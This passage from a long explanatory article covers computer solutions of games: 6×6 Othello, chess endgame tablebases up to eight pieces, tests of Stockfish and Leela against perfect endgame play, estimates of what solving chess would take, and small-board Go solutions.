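The 8 × 8 program may miss a win after its opponent blunders. In November 2026, Takizawa published a semi-strong solution for the 6 × 6 board, which lets a computer take full advantage of every mistake. Researchers already knew that White, who moves second, wins on this board by 20 discs to 16 if both sides play perfectly.

The table below compares the number of different positions in each computation. Positions count as one if they differ only by rotation, reflection, or exchanging both the two colours and the player to move.

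| 6 × 6 Othello | Different positions |
|---|---|
| Weak solution | 1,339,211,721 |
| Semi-strong solution: stored for play | 97,252,321 |
| Semi-strong solution: needed only for checking | 42,889,981,900 |
| All legal positions with up to 25 discs | 4,473,922,545,824 |

To play perfectly, a computer needs only the 97 million stored positions. The set of positions that show why no other move would have been better is about 440 times larger, and anyone who wants to verify the solution has to store those positions or search them again. The public release takes up 138.4 GB.

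The semi-strong proof is about 32 times the size of the weak one, but the part stored for play is much smaller than either proof. In Connect Four, positions stored for play make up about two-thirds of the semi-strong proof. Takizawa could not isolate the reason for this difference because the two experiments varied in several ways. The Othello solution records exact margins, while the Connect Four solution records only wins, draws and losses. The Connect Four experiment also used an existing strong solution to choose moves.

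Like the Connect Four counts, the Othello counts leave out the work of finding the best moves. Takizawa has no record of the total computing time.

Listing every legal position was much harder. Takizawa built the list one disc at a time, but ran out of storage after completing the positions with 25 discs and 11 squares still empty. The list already had more than 100 times as many positions as the whole semi-strong proof, and the number was still roughly doubling with each disc. Yen and colleagues had reported a strong solution of 6 × 6 Othello in 2014, using volunteers' computers, but Takizawa found no public database for checking it.

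## Chess endings: perfect play with seven pieces or fewer

Computers can play chess perfectly once seven or fewer pieces are left, counting kings and pawns. As in checkers, the end of the game has few enough positions to list, and their exact results can be stored in a table, which chess players call a tablebase. The tablebases for up to seven pieces are a strong solution of the end of the game, except for the rare positions in which a player may still castle, which they omit. They do not give the value of the opening position.

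Programs fill these tables by retrograde analysis, as the checkers team did, starting from checkmates.

### What a tablebase stores and how a program reads it

The basic entry for each position is a win, draw or loss for the player to move. A program with only this information could move from one winning position to another without ever finishing the game, so most tablebases also store a distance. *Op1*, a post on the free chess site Lichess, describes three kinds. Distance to mate counts the full moves until checkmate. Distance to conversion counts to the next capture or promotion that keeps the win, or to checkmate if that comes first. Distance to zeroing also stops at any other pawn move that keeps the win. Its name comes from the counter for the fifty-move rule, which returns to zero after every capture or pawn move.

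A program's choice of move can depend on which of these distances it minimises. Suppose White can win either by taking a rook immediately and giving mate on the third move, or by ignoring the rook and giving mate on the second. A program that minimises distance to mate ignores the rook, while one that minimises distance to conversion takes it.

To choose a move, a program looks up the position after each legal move, keeps the moves with the best result, and uses the distance to decide among them. The table can leave out the positions themselves because the program can calculate where each one belongs in the list. With king and queen against king, for example, rotating or reflecting the board can always bring the lone king to one of ten squares. The other king then has at most 60 possible squares and the queen 62, which gives about 37,000 arrangements. The program uses the pieces on the board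 to choose which file to open, and their squares to calculate a place in the list. It then finds the compressed block that contains this place, unpacks it and reads the value.

Lichess's newest tables store distances only for wins and use a single marker for both draws and losses. The server therefore guesses which side is winning. If the guess is right, one lookup is enough. Otherwise the server finds the marker, swaps the colours and looks again, so a draw always takes two lookups.

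### From five pieces to seven

Each extra piece can stand on about 60 squares and can be of several kinds, so the tables grow quickly.

| Pieces | Legal positions | Growth from one piece fewer | Syzygy tables | Distance-to-mate tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25,912,594,054 | × 207 | 0.98 GB | 7 GB |
| 6 | 3,787,154,440,416 | × 146 | 160 GB | 1.2 TB |
| 7 | 423,836,835,667,331 | × 112 | 18.4 TB | 140 TB |
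| 8 | 38,176,306,877,748,245 | × 90 | 1,500–2,000 TB (estimate) | None |

Researchers had computed individual seven-piece tables for years before a group at Moscow State University finished a nearly complete set in 2012 on the Lomonosov supercomputer. The set filled 140 TB and gave the distance to mate, but omitted endings with six pieces against a lone king. In 2018 Bojun Guo finished a complete set of Syzygy tables, using a program by Ronald de Man. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* reports that the work took five months and that the tables fit into 18.4 TB, or about 0.35 bits per position. It gives the size of the Lomonosov set as 100 TB rather than 140 TB.

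The drop from 140 TB to 18.4 TB comes partly from better compression and partly from storing the distance to zeroing, which is usually a smaller number than the distance to mate. The six-piece sets differ in size by about the same factor, and even a distance-to-mate set from 2026 needs 1.2 TB for six pieces. Syzygy also saves space in positions where a capture already settles the result. The table can hold whatever value compresses best there, because a program will check captures anyway.

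### Extrapolating to eight pieces and to 32

Extrapolating the table size to eight pieces is fairly safe because Kirill Kryukov has counted the positions exactly. If they compress as well as the seven-piece ones, the tables will take about 1,700 TB, within de Man's estimate of 1,500 to 2,000 TB.

Continuing at the same rate to 32 pieces would mean multiplying by 90 another 24 times, giving about 3 × 10^63 positions. That is far too many, since John Tromp's 2021 estimate for all legal chess positions is about 4.8 × 10^44. The growth factor is already falling, and it must eventually drop below one. When all 32 pieces are on the board, neither side has captured anything, so every pawn is still on its original file and none has been able to get past the opposing pawn and promote.

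Based on Tromp's figure and 0.35 bits per position, a table for the whole game would take about 2 × 10^43 bytes, or 10^30 times the space of the seven-piece Syzygy set. This estimate holds only if crowded positions compress as well as sparse ones and storage grows in proportion to the number of positions. *Compressed Game Solving* (2024) reports slower storage growth when whole sets of positions are represented as finite automata, which resemble the decision diagrams used for Connect Four. The aim is for storage to grow like the square root of the number of positions, with the computation running directly on the compressed sets. According to the paper, this is likely only for sets with a regular structure, and nobody knows whether the won positions of full chess are regular enough.

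### Wins that take hundreds of moves

The longest forced mate with seven pieces takes 549 full moves when White plays to win as fast as possible and Black plays to hold out as long as possible. The record with six pieces is 262. The Dutch writer Tim Krabbé said that a grandmaster understands the moves in the long six-piece wins no better than someone who learned chess yesterday.

The record for the longest win roughly doubled from six pieces to seven, so some people expected a win of a thousand full moves with eight. Marc Bourzutschky, who worked on seven-piece tables more than twenty years ago, has so far found one of 584. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) reported on his early results. The 584 moves are a distance to conversion, and the seven-piece record on that measure is 517. In ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases*, Bourzutschky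 suggests that the increase may be modest because eight pieces can divide evenly between the players. The eight-piece tables are also incomplete, so a longer win may still turn up.

Tablebases have also overturned some conclusions that people reached by analysis and confirmed others. In 1851 Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling proposed that a knight could draw against two bishops by setting up a fortress. The tables show that the bishops generally win, though it can take 78 full moves. Analysts needed about thirty years to establish that Black had only one drawing move, a bishop retreat to the corner, in a famous ending from the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov. A tablebase lookup now confirms this result instantly.

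People also make mistakes in much simpler positions. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) used tablebases to check moves in a large collection of recorded games, counting a move as an error if it made the result worse. Amateurs had high error rates in positions with only a few pieces, and even the world's best players made a non-trivial number of mistakes.

### How the fifty-move rule changes the result

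In tournament chess, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. Many of the longest wins are therefore draws in practice. In the seven-piece position with the 517-move record, Black can claim a draw long before White captures anything. Players call a position like this a cursed win for the stronger side and a blessed loss for the weaker side.

The world chess federation, FIDE, began allowing exceptions to the fifty-move rule in 1974 for endings that take longer to win. In 1988 it extended the limit to seventy-five full moves for six kinds of ending, but as computers found longer and longer wins, it restored the limit of fifty for all endings in 1992. Since 2014, the international federation for correspondence chess has let players claim a result from a tablebase without applying the fifty-move rule, so the same position can be a win by correspondence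 and a draw at the board.

The fifty-move rule also makes the number of turns, counting both players', since the last capture or pawn move part of the position. Suppose that number is 99 and Black, to move, can delay mate by only one turn. If Black has a legal move that is neither a capture nor a pawn move, it is the hundredth such turn, and Black can claim a draw. A table normally gives the result as if the count were zero. Distance to zeroing is useful because a program that follows it makes its next capture or pawn move as soon as possible, and so avoids the fifty-move limit whenever it can. A program that plays for the quickest mate may reach the limit before it delivers mate.

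Cursed wins can be rare even in endings that have them. With five knights against a queen, de Man counted nearly 100 billion winning positions with the knights' side to move. The fifty-move rule turns about 15 million of them, or 0.015%, into draws.

### Eight pieces: half of practice, about one percent of the total

In February 2026 Lichess announced tables for a large group of eight-piece positions. Bourzutschky computed them, and Niklas Fiekas helped put them online. The set, called op1, covers positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file. It leaves out endings in which one side has only a king and a pawn.

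Neither of the facing pawns can promote until something is captured, which makes the computation much easier. A capture leads to a seven-piece position, whose result is already known. If another pawn promotes without capturing, the facing pair remains, so the new position is still in op1, with one pawn fewer. Bourzutschky could therefore start with positions that have only the two facing pawns and add pawns one at a time, without computing any eight-piece position outside op1. This shortcut does not work in general. To solve rook and three pawns against rook and pawn completely, a program first needs the results of 175 other eight-piece endings, because a pawn may promote to a queen, rook, bishop or knight.

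Op1 has about 5 × 10^14 positions, slightly more than the complete seven-piece set but only 1.3% of all eight-piece positions. Lichess found that it covers about half of the eight-piece endings that people and programs reach in real games. A game starts with eight pairs of facing pawns, and often at least one pair survives. The data takes up 63 TiB (69 TB), and Bourzutschky sent it from the United States to Europe on three hard drives.

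The public tables still lack all eight-piece endings without pawns and all those in which no two pawns face each other. In the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion*, Nordlandia (2026) asked whether all eight-piece tables might be feasible around 2030. De Man pointed to statistics suggesting that Bourzutschky had already computed a large share of the pawnless endings, but did not know whether Bourzutschky had kept the tables.

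In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, de Man, who posts as syzygy, released a program in May 2026 that can compute eight-piece tables on an ordinary computer with plenty of disk space. The complete set has 2,520 tables, and he did not expect it to be finished before the end of 2030. His second table, four knights against two rooks, took less than six hours, but the largest tables are 48 times as big. The 792 endings with exactly one pawn might take a month each, or 66 years on a single machine. Many computers could share the work, but someone would still have to store the result. Koistinen (2026), in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, offered to host two to three thousand terabytes.

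Repeating a computation has again been a useful check. De Man's statistics for four knights against two rooks match Bourzutschky's exactly. For five knights against a queen, the two agree on the number of legal positions, but their counts of wins with the knights' side to move differ by 459 out of nearly 100 billion. De Man did not explain the difference when he posted the figures in June.

### Strong engines against exact results

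Researchers can also use tablebases to measure how far a strong chess program is from perfect play. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program whose neural network learns from games the program plays against itself. The network gives each legal move a probability and estimates the value of the position. A search then tries out promising lines, evaluating one new position in each simulation, and averages the estimates.

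The test covered all three- and four-piece endings that the team considered non-trivial, using only positions in which a wrong move could change the result. A mistake was a move that turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The team compared a strong network with an early version with little training. In three-piece endings, the strong network made five mistakes on its own and none with 400 simulations per move. The totals for the six four-piece endings, with 20.6 million positions, are as follows.

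| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,061,880 (10%) | 171,936 (0.83%) |
| Strong | 47,581 (0.23%) | 714 (0.0035%) |

Search removed 98.5% of the strong network's mistakes, leaving an error rate of about one in 29,000 in endings with only two pieces besides the kings. Some kinds of position were much harder than average. When a queen faced a rook and the right result was a draw, the strong network went wrong in 2% of positions without search and about 0.001% with 1,600 simulations.

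How well search corrects a mistake depends on the network's value estimates. In one position, a queen move to g1 wins and a queen move to a1 only draws. The network gave the drawing move a slightly higher probability, but it gave the position after the winning move a much higher value, so a few simulations corrected the choice. In another position, the network alone chose the winning pawn move, and search made the decision worse. The network overestimated the value of a king move that only draws, and the program chose that move until it had run more than 2,000 simulations. In a third, both the network and the search were wrong, and the program needed about 12,000 simulations to find a win.

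Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, extended the test to a sample of positions with queen and rook against queen. Draws were much harder to play correctly than wins, and more search again helped a great deal.

Stockfish, a leading engine built on alpha-beta search, also makes mistakes when it relies on its network alone. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared the two programs in endings with three to five pieces, at settings meant to give them similar strength. Without search, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, compared with 1.32% and 1.07% for Leela. With queen and rook against a single pawn, 87% of Stockfish's mistakes in winning positions came when White was attacking the pawn, which human players usually just take. A search of 400 positions greatly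 reduced both programs' mistakes in the four endings where the team tried it.

These tests do not count a slow win as a mistake, so they do not show how often a program would run into the fifty-move rule. They also give every position equal weight, however unlikely it is to arise in a game. Exact tables now make little difference to the score in real games. In a 50,000-game match posted in *Tablebase suggestion*, Stockfish without six-piece tables scored 49.82% against Stockfish with them.

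## Chess from the opening position: solvable in principle, unsolved in practice

The opening position has 32 pieces, four times as many as the largest endings in any public tablebase, and nobody knows its value. Backward induction would find it, given enough time, as Claude Shannon noted in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He also estimated how long this would take.

### Counting games

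Shannon's figures came from master games. A typical position had about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black gave about 900 continuations, which he rounded to 10^3. A typical game lasted about 40 full moves before one side resigned, and raising 10^3 to the 40th power gives 10^120 lines of play. Shannon wrote that a machine checking one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move, though his own figures give about 3 × 10^106 years.

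The estimate depends heavily on the length of the game. In the 2025 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a competition between chess programs, games averaged 82 full moves, according to *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025). At that length, Shannon's method would give about 10^245. The number of all possible games is far larger than either figure. *Chess Problems by Computer* notes that this number had no upper limit until July 2014, because players do not have to claim a draw under the fifty-move rule. Since then, a game has ended automatically after 75 full moves without a capture or pawn move.

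### Counting positions

Chess has far fewer positions than games because many games pass through the same positions. The first five moves by each side can be played in 69 trillion ways, but they lead to only 85 billion positions.

Shannon put the number of positions at roughly 10^43, using the formula 64! / (32! × 8!² × 2⁶). 64!/32! counts the ways to place 32 different pieces on 64 squares. Dividing by 8! twice accounts for each side's eight identical pawns, and dividing by 2 six times accounts for each side's pairs of rooks, knights and bishops. The formula ignores captures and promotions, and it includes arrangements that cannot occur in a game, such as those with pawns on the first rank.

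No formula can pick out exactly the legal positions, since showing that a position is impossible can take pages of reasoning. *On the number of chess positions* (Tromp, 2021) therefore estimates the number by sampling, as Allis had done for tic-tac-toe. Tromp first wrote a program that assigns a number to each of about 8.7 × 10^45 candidate positions, including all the legal ones, and can construct the candidate for any given number. It sets whose turn it is, then the castling and en passant rights, the pawns and finally the other pieces. It also excludes some impossible positions, such as those with more promotions than the captures would have allowed.

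Tromp then drew a million of these numbers at random. For each candidate position, he and Peter Österlund, who wrote the chess program Texel, looked for either a sequence of legal moves leading to it from the opening position or a proof that none exists. They found 56,011 legal positions, or 5.6% of the sample. Taking 5.6% of 8.7 × 10^45 gives 4.89 × 10^44.

This is slightly too high because some positions appear in the numbered list more than once. A position that appears twice is twice as likely to turn up in the sample, so it should count as half. With that correction, the estimate is 4.79 × 10^44, with a 95% margin of error of 0.04 × 10^44. Tromp first corrected for duplicates in a slightly different way and got 4.68 × 10^44. Österlund pointed out the mistake, and the new figure fell outside the old margin of error, which covered only random sampling error. Another digit of accuracy would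 take about a hundred times as many samples, and Tromp decided it was not worth the effort.

Most of these positions look nothing like normal chess. In the forum thread *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* (Laight and Tromp, 2025), Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, remarked that the sampled positions had too many rooks and knights to be likely in real games. He suggested counting plausible positions instead. Tromp replied that any definition of "plausible" would be arbitrary and would exclude some positions that people have reached. The extra pieces come from promotions. Without promotions, at most about 4 × 10^37 arrangements of the board are possible, less than a millionth of the total.

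### What Elon Musk and Chess.com were counting

Elon Musk and Chess.com, the largest chess website, argued publicly about these two numbers in September 2026. *Elon Musk Reignites Years-Long Feud With Chess.com After Bold Claim* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that Musk wrote on 3 September that very few chess moves are "not utterly stupid" and that chess would one day be fully solved. The employee who runs Chess.com's X account replied "Skill issue". According to *Elon Musk humiliated in public spat with world's biggest chess website* (Raw Story, 2026), the employee added that possible chess games outnumber the atoms in the observable universe by about 40 orders of magnitude, and that solving chess would mean mapping every game. Musk answered that this was wrong because there are about 40 orders of magnitude fewer legal positions than atoms.

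Gomez (2026) pointed out in *Chess Website Humiliates Elon Musk on X* that one side was counting games and the other positions. The number of atoms in the observable universe is usually estimated at 10^80. Shannon's figure of 10^120 games is indeed 40 orders of magnitude larger, but Tromp's number of positions is about 35 orders of magnitude smaller, not 40.

Neither number measures the work needed to solve chess, because a solver doesn't need to store every game or even look at most of them. Connect Four's game tree has about 10^21 end points, but Takizawa's search established the game's value with 96 million positions. Raw Story overlooked this when it repeated the Chess.com argument and called solving chess physically impossible, on the grounds that a computer the size of the universe would run out of atoms before it had stored every game.

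Musk's number is more relevant, since a table of all legal positions would be a strong solution. But he also predicted that chess would be "fully solved like checkers", and researchers have solved checkers only weakly, with a proof that covers fewer than one in three million of its positions.

His remark about stupid moves is true of playing chess but misleading about solving it. If each player had three sensible moves at every turn, a game of 40 full moves could go in about 10^38 ways, a tiny fraction of 10^120. A proof that White can draw needs to consider only one good move for White in each position, but it has to cover every legal reply by Black, however stupid.

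### How large might a proof be?

Applying the square-root rule for alpha-beta search to Shannon's tree gives a search of 10^60 positions. This is probably much too high, because the same rule gave 10^29 for Othello and the actual search visited 1.5 × 10^18. The number of possible positions in the game may be a better starting point for an estimate. The last column of the table shows the power to which that number must be raised to equal the size of the search.

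| Game | Positions | Positions covered by the proof | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 | 1.4 × 10^14 | 0.68 |
| Othello | 10^28 | 1.5 × 10^18 | 0.65 |
| Chess, if the same powers applied | 4.8 × 10^44 | 10^29 to 10^30 | 0.65 to 0.68 |

Multiplying the exponent in Tromp's number, about 10^44.7, by 0.65 gives 29, and multiplying it by 0.68 gives a little over 30. The chess search would therefore be roughly 10^11 to 10^12 times the size of the Othello search. The Othello search would have taken a single processor core about 1,300 years, so a billion such cores would need somewhere between a hundred thousand and two million years for chess.

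Two games are too few to establish a general rule. Changing the exponent by only 0.05 would change the estimate for chess by a factor of about 170. The estimate also depends on the count of positions used, and starting from the 4 × 10^37 arrangements without promotions, the same exponents give only 10^24 to 10^26. Chess also lacks the compulsory captures of checkers and the 60-move limit of Othello. Players can delay captures for a long time, and tablebases cover only positions with a few pieces left.

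All these figures are for a weak solution. A semi-strong solution would be larger, as it was in Connect Four and 6 × 6 Othello.

### Chess with different rules

Estimates of how hard a game is to solve can be badly wrong when they are based on its size, as losing chess shows. It has the same board and starting position as chess, but a player wins by getting rid of all their pieces, captures are compulsory, and the king can be captured like any other piece. In 2016 Mark Watkins completed a weak solution, showing that White wins by first moving the king's pawn one square forward.

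Shannon's formula gives the same number of positions for losing chess as for chess. Raising that number to the powers in the table would predict a search of 10^28 to 10^29 positions, billions of times as large as the one for Othello and far beyond any computer in 2016. Compulsory captures made the proof feasible. For example, if Black answers White's winning first move by advancing the b-pawn two squares, White's only legal move is to take it with the bishop. White can often force Black's move in the same way, so the proof doesn't have to cover dozens of other replies.

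Another way to make chess easier to solve is to shrink the board. In Gardner's minichess, played on a 5 × 5 board, each side has five pawns and a king, queen, rook, bishop and knight. Mehdi Mhalla and Frédéric Prost weakly solved it in 2013, showing that it is a draw. Shannon's formula, adapted to this board, gives about 9 × 10^18 arrangements of the full set of pieces, compared with about 5 × 10^42 on the normal board.

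Some changes to the rules of chess make the game almost trivial. In Maharajah and the Sepoys, Black has a normal army and White has a single piece that can move like a queen or a knight. Black has a winning strategy that a person can memorise.

### Will anyone solve it?

Chess programs can now beat the world champion, and *The future of chess*, an article in the journal of the International Computer Games Association, calls the value of the opening position the remaining question. Opinions differ on whether anyone will answer it.

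Hans-Joachim Bremermann, who taught mathematics and biophysics at Berkeley, argued in 1965 that the speed of light, quantum mechanics and thermodynamics limit every possible computer, and that none will ever examine the whole tree of chess. His argument still holds for a tree of 10^120 lines. But a search of 10^30 positions would be smaller by a factor of 10^90, and it is out of reach at present because it would take too much computing. Bremermann did not rule out perfect play by some method that avoids searching the whole tree.

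Schaeffer, who led the checkers project, thought that no one could even try to solve chess without a breakthrough such as quantum computing. Checkers took him 18 years, and it has only about the square root of the number of positions in chess. But he did not call solving chess impossible, because he had learned from the project never to underestimate advances in technology.

Takizawa's Othello proof visited about ten thousand times as many positions as the checkers proof had sixteen years earlier. If the largest feasible search kept growing at that rate, it would reach the rough estimate for chess around 2070, or around 2100 if it only doubled every two years. Both dates are at least as uncertain as the estimate, and the first also assumes that budgets and methods keep improving as they did between the two proofs.

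Musk wrote that artificial superintelligence would instead find ways to "solve and compress" chess that people could not comprehend. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Is Insisting He Knows More About Chess Than Chess.com*, objected that nobody knows whether such a system is possible. Compression also works only if there is a pattern to find. Nim has a simple exact formula, but Shannon thought that chess probably does not, because its rules are so arbitrary and complicated. Nobody has proved that, and losing chess shows that a game on the full board can have a surprisingly short proof. Musk gave no reason to think that chess has one too, but if it does, a sufficiently capable AI might find it long before computers could process 10^30 positions.

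### The evidence for a draw

Most people who have studied the question expect chess to be a draw with perfect play. Shannon thought in 1950 that master games were evidence for this, and the evidence has become much stronger since.

Some of the best evidence comes from correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult engines and tablebases. CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, lists the results of the world championship finals.

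| Final | Games | White won | Drawn | Black won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (1950–53) | 85 | 43.5% | 25.9% | 30.6% |
| 10th (1978–84) | 120 | 32.5% | 43.3% | 24.2% |
| 20th (2004–11) | 105 | 17.1% | 67.6% | 15.2% |
| 30th (2017–19) | 136 | 4.4% | 93.4% | 2.2% |
| 32nd (2020–22) | 136 | 5.1% | 87.5% | 7.4% |

The 32nd final had fewer draws mainly because of one player, who lost 13 of the 17 games that had a winner. Of the 120 games he didn't play in, 116 were draws, or 97%, according to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*. His losses may have had little to do with chess. Someone in a US Chess forum thread, *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champio*, checked a couple of them with Stockfish and found the final positions even.

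Jon Edwards won that final with two wins and fourteen draws. The Spectator reported that he spent thousands of hours trying to win one of the drawn games. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), Edwards attributes the many draws to powerful computers, carefully prepared openings and good defence. Russian players, who could not get such computers because of sanctions, finished near the bottom of the Correspondence Chess Olympiad.

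If White had a forced win that stronger players could find, White should win more often as play improves. White's wins have instead fallen from over 40% of games to about 5%, and Black's have fallen too. The experts also correctly expected checkers and Othello to be draws before anyone proved it.

Matches between engines are harder to interpret, because the organisers often choose openings that favour one side. *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) reports that Stockfish beat Leela Chess Zero in the 2025 TCEC final by 36 wins to 21, with only 43 draws. The engines play each opening twice, swapping colours, so neither gains an overall advantage from the imbalance. The Spectator explains that TCEC uses risky and unbalanced openings to avoid sterile play. The wins are therefore weak evidence about the normal starting position, but the need for such openings suggests that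 the engines would otherwise draw too often to make an interesting match.

### Why this is not a proof

A game can end in a draw even if one player could have forced a win. The post on the 32nd final describes its 116 draws as games without errors, which can be true only if the opening position is a draw. If White can force a win from the start, White made at least one mistake in each of those games.

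The games are also not independent tests, because the players use the same few engines and have abandoned the same openings. If the engines cannot find a win, everybody is likely to miss it. Some forced wins in the tablebases take hundreds of full moves with only seven pieces on the board, and nobody knows how long the longest wins are with all 32.

Even a forced win for Black remains possible, though it seems unlikely. Shannon showed that it would be impossible if players could pass instead of moving. If White had a winning first move, White would play it. Otherwise White would pass, and Black would face the same position with the colours reversed. Since White had no winning move there, Black would have none either, and White would get at least a draw. The argument fails in real chess because players have to move even when every move makes their position worse. The opening position could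 in principle be one in which moving first is a disadvantage.

### What engines do instead

Chess engines avoid this problem by stopping their search long before the end of the game. They use an evaluation function to estimate the value of the positions where they stop, then work backward from those estimates as if they were final results.

Shannon proposed this method too. His evaluation function gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracted half a point for each doubled, isolated or backward pawn and added a tenth of a point for each legal move. Suppose both sides have the same pieces and pawns, except that White has a rook where Black has a bishop. If White also has one more isolated pawn and four more legal moves, White's advantage is 5 − 3 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9 points. Shannon offered these numbers only as an illustration. He noted that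 such principles hold only statistically and that each probably has exceptions.

Such an estimate also makes sense only when the position is not about to change sharply. If White's queen has just taken Black's and Black can recapture, the function shows White nine points ahead until Black does. Shannon therefore wanted programs to follow exchanges to the end before evaluating the position.

Search depth is limited because each extra move multiplies the work. With 30 legal moves per position, a computer that examines a hundred million positions a second can look less than eight moves ahead in an hour if it considers every move. Alpha-beta search with perfect move ordering would roughly double that, to about fifteen. A game in which each player makes 40 moves has 80 in total. Modern engines look much further ahead along some lines by skipping moves that seem unpromising, which improves their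 play but would leave gaps in a proof.

An exact evaluation function for chess would rate every position as won, drawn or lost. Shannon imagined two perfect players sitting down and looking at the board, after which either one resigns or they agree to a draw. Engines use a finer scale because they lack the exact value, and because a finer scale helps them choose positions where an imperfect opponent is more likely to make a mistake.

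The strongest engine is probably Stockfish, which replaced hand-written rules like Shannon's with a neural network. The Stockfish team released version 19 in 2026. They trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a Leela network, so it learns mostly from another program's estimates rather than proven results. In the team's tests, version 19 gained up to 44 rating points over version 18, enough to score about 56% against it.

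*CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) did not yet rate Stockfish 19. It rated Stockfish 18 at 3829 in one form of chess with shuffled starting positions, just ahead of a newer engine, Reckless, at 3822. In another such form, Reckless led by 4101 to 4093, a difference within the margin of error. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish beat Reckless by 59 points to 41 in the 2026 TCEC final.

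The best human players have ratings a little above 2800, but engine ratings are not directly comparable, because engines earn them by playing each other. For the same reason, a rating doesn't measure how close an engine is to perfect play. At the longest time limit used by Computer Chess Index (2026), Stockfish gained 137 points in less than two years between version 10 (2018) and version 12 (2020), but only 66 in the nearly four years between versions 15 and 18. The slowdown could mean that little is left to improve, or only that strong engines draw too many games against each other for their remaining mistakes to affect their ratings.

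## Go: superhuman play that can still be beaten

Ratings do not show how close chess engines are to perfect play. The evidence is clearer in Go, where programs far stronger than any human have lost most of their games against an opponent that amateurs can beat.

Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 × 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opposing group captures it and takes its stones off the board. Players may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under Chinese scoring, each player then counts their own stones and the empty points they surround. White usually receives extra points, called komi, for moving second.

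### Counting the positions

Each of the 361 points on a Go board can be empty, black or white, so there are 3^361, or about 1.7 × 10^172, arrangements. An arrangement is legal if every group has a liberty, according to MathWorld. On a 2 × 2 board, 57 of the 81 arrangements are legal. The other 24 are the 16 full boards and 8 boards with one empty point, where the stone diagonally opposite that point is next to two enemy stones.

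Tromp and Farnebäck (2016) counted the legal arrangements on the full board exactly in *Combinatorics of Go*. There are about 2.1 × 10^170, more than 10^125 times the estimated number of chess positions. Their program fills the board one point at a time and records only what matters at the edge of the filled part, such as which groups there still need a liberty. It counts all partial boards with the same information at the edge together, so it never has to list them. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 30 in chess.

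### Boards small enough to solve

The largest square Go board that anyone has solved is 5 × 5. Erik van der Werf and colleagues published the solution in 2003, showing that Black starts in the centre and wins all 25 points. Their program, MIGOS, used alpha-beta search and a table of positions it had already searched. It also recognised groups that the opponent could never capture, so it could often stop well before the end of the game. The first solution took 2.7 hours, but van der Werf and Winands report in *Solving Go for Rectangular Boards* that by 2009 an improved version needed only 14 minutes.

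The improved program solved most rectangular boards of up to 30 points and corrected several published human analyses. On the 4 × 7 board, for example, the published analysis gave Black a 4-point win, but MIGOS found that Black can win all 28 points.

These results depend on how the rules treat repetition. Without a restriction, players could capture and recapture the same stones forever. MIGOS used a simple rule chosen to make solving easier, but many rule sets use superko, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of the whole board. Under superko, whether a move is legal depends on the entire game so far, so stored results are unsafe to reuse. Repetition caused the same problem in checkers.

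Randall and colleagues (2024) were the first to solve 5 × 5 Go under superko, in *Expected Work Search*, taking 5.25 hours. Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, took 16 minutes, partly because of faster hardware. They proved that a stored winning strategy usually still works after a different history. It fails mainly when one of the winner's moves would recreate an arrangement from the new history, making that move illegal. If one of the loser's moves becomes illegal for the same reason, the loser only has fewer options. Two further checks cover moves that were illegal only in the old history, and stones captured earlier. On the 3 × 7 board, reusing results cut the search from 664 billion steps to 112 million.

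Superko can also change the result, reducing Black's win on the 4 × 7 board from 28 points to 12. In the best line MIGOS found, White can make a capture that Black may not reverse because that would recreate an earlier board position, so a White group survives.

Van der Werf and Winands expected someone to solve the 6 × 6 board within five years, but it was still unsolved in October 2026. Kharma and Schintke estimate that solving it would take 50 days or more on a machine running 192 threads. In their results, the work grows about tenfold for every two or three points added to the board. If that continued, the full board would take more than 10^100 times as much work as a board of 30 points.

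### The 7 × 7 solution that was not a proof

Huang (2015) announced in *7x7 Go is weakly solved* that the Chinese professional Li Zhe had solved the 7 × 7 board, with a 9-point win for Black. But Li had not searched every reply. In lecture slides, Li (2023) labelled the result "human calculation" and put a question mark after one of the values.

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, later found a strong cut for White that earlier analyses had missed. KataGo's *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* (2021) reports that the cut lowers Black's probable result from 9 points to 8 under Japanese scoring but leaves it at 9 under Chinese scoring. Li's value for Chinese rules may therefore be right, but a proof would have had to account for the cut. According to the website for KataGo's opening books, its 7 × 7 analysis is not a proof either, although most of its main lines are probably optimal.

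A program can win every game without playing perfectly. An older program won all twenty of its 7 × 7 games against professionals, but Chou and colleagues (2011) found in *Towards a solution of 7x7 Go with Meta-MCTS* that one of the professionals might have won by playing without error.

### Why looking a few moves ahead failed

For decades, programmers had little success in Go with the method that worked in chess, a search of limited depth with an evaluation function. With 250 legal moves per position in Go, a computer that could search almost eight moves ahead in an hour in chess would search fewer than five ahead in the same time.

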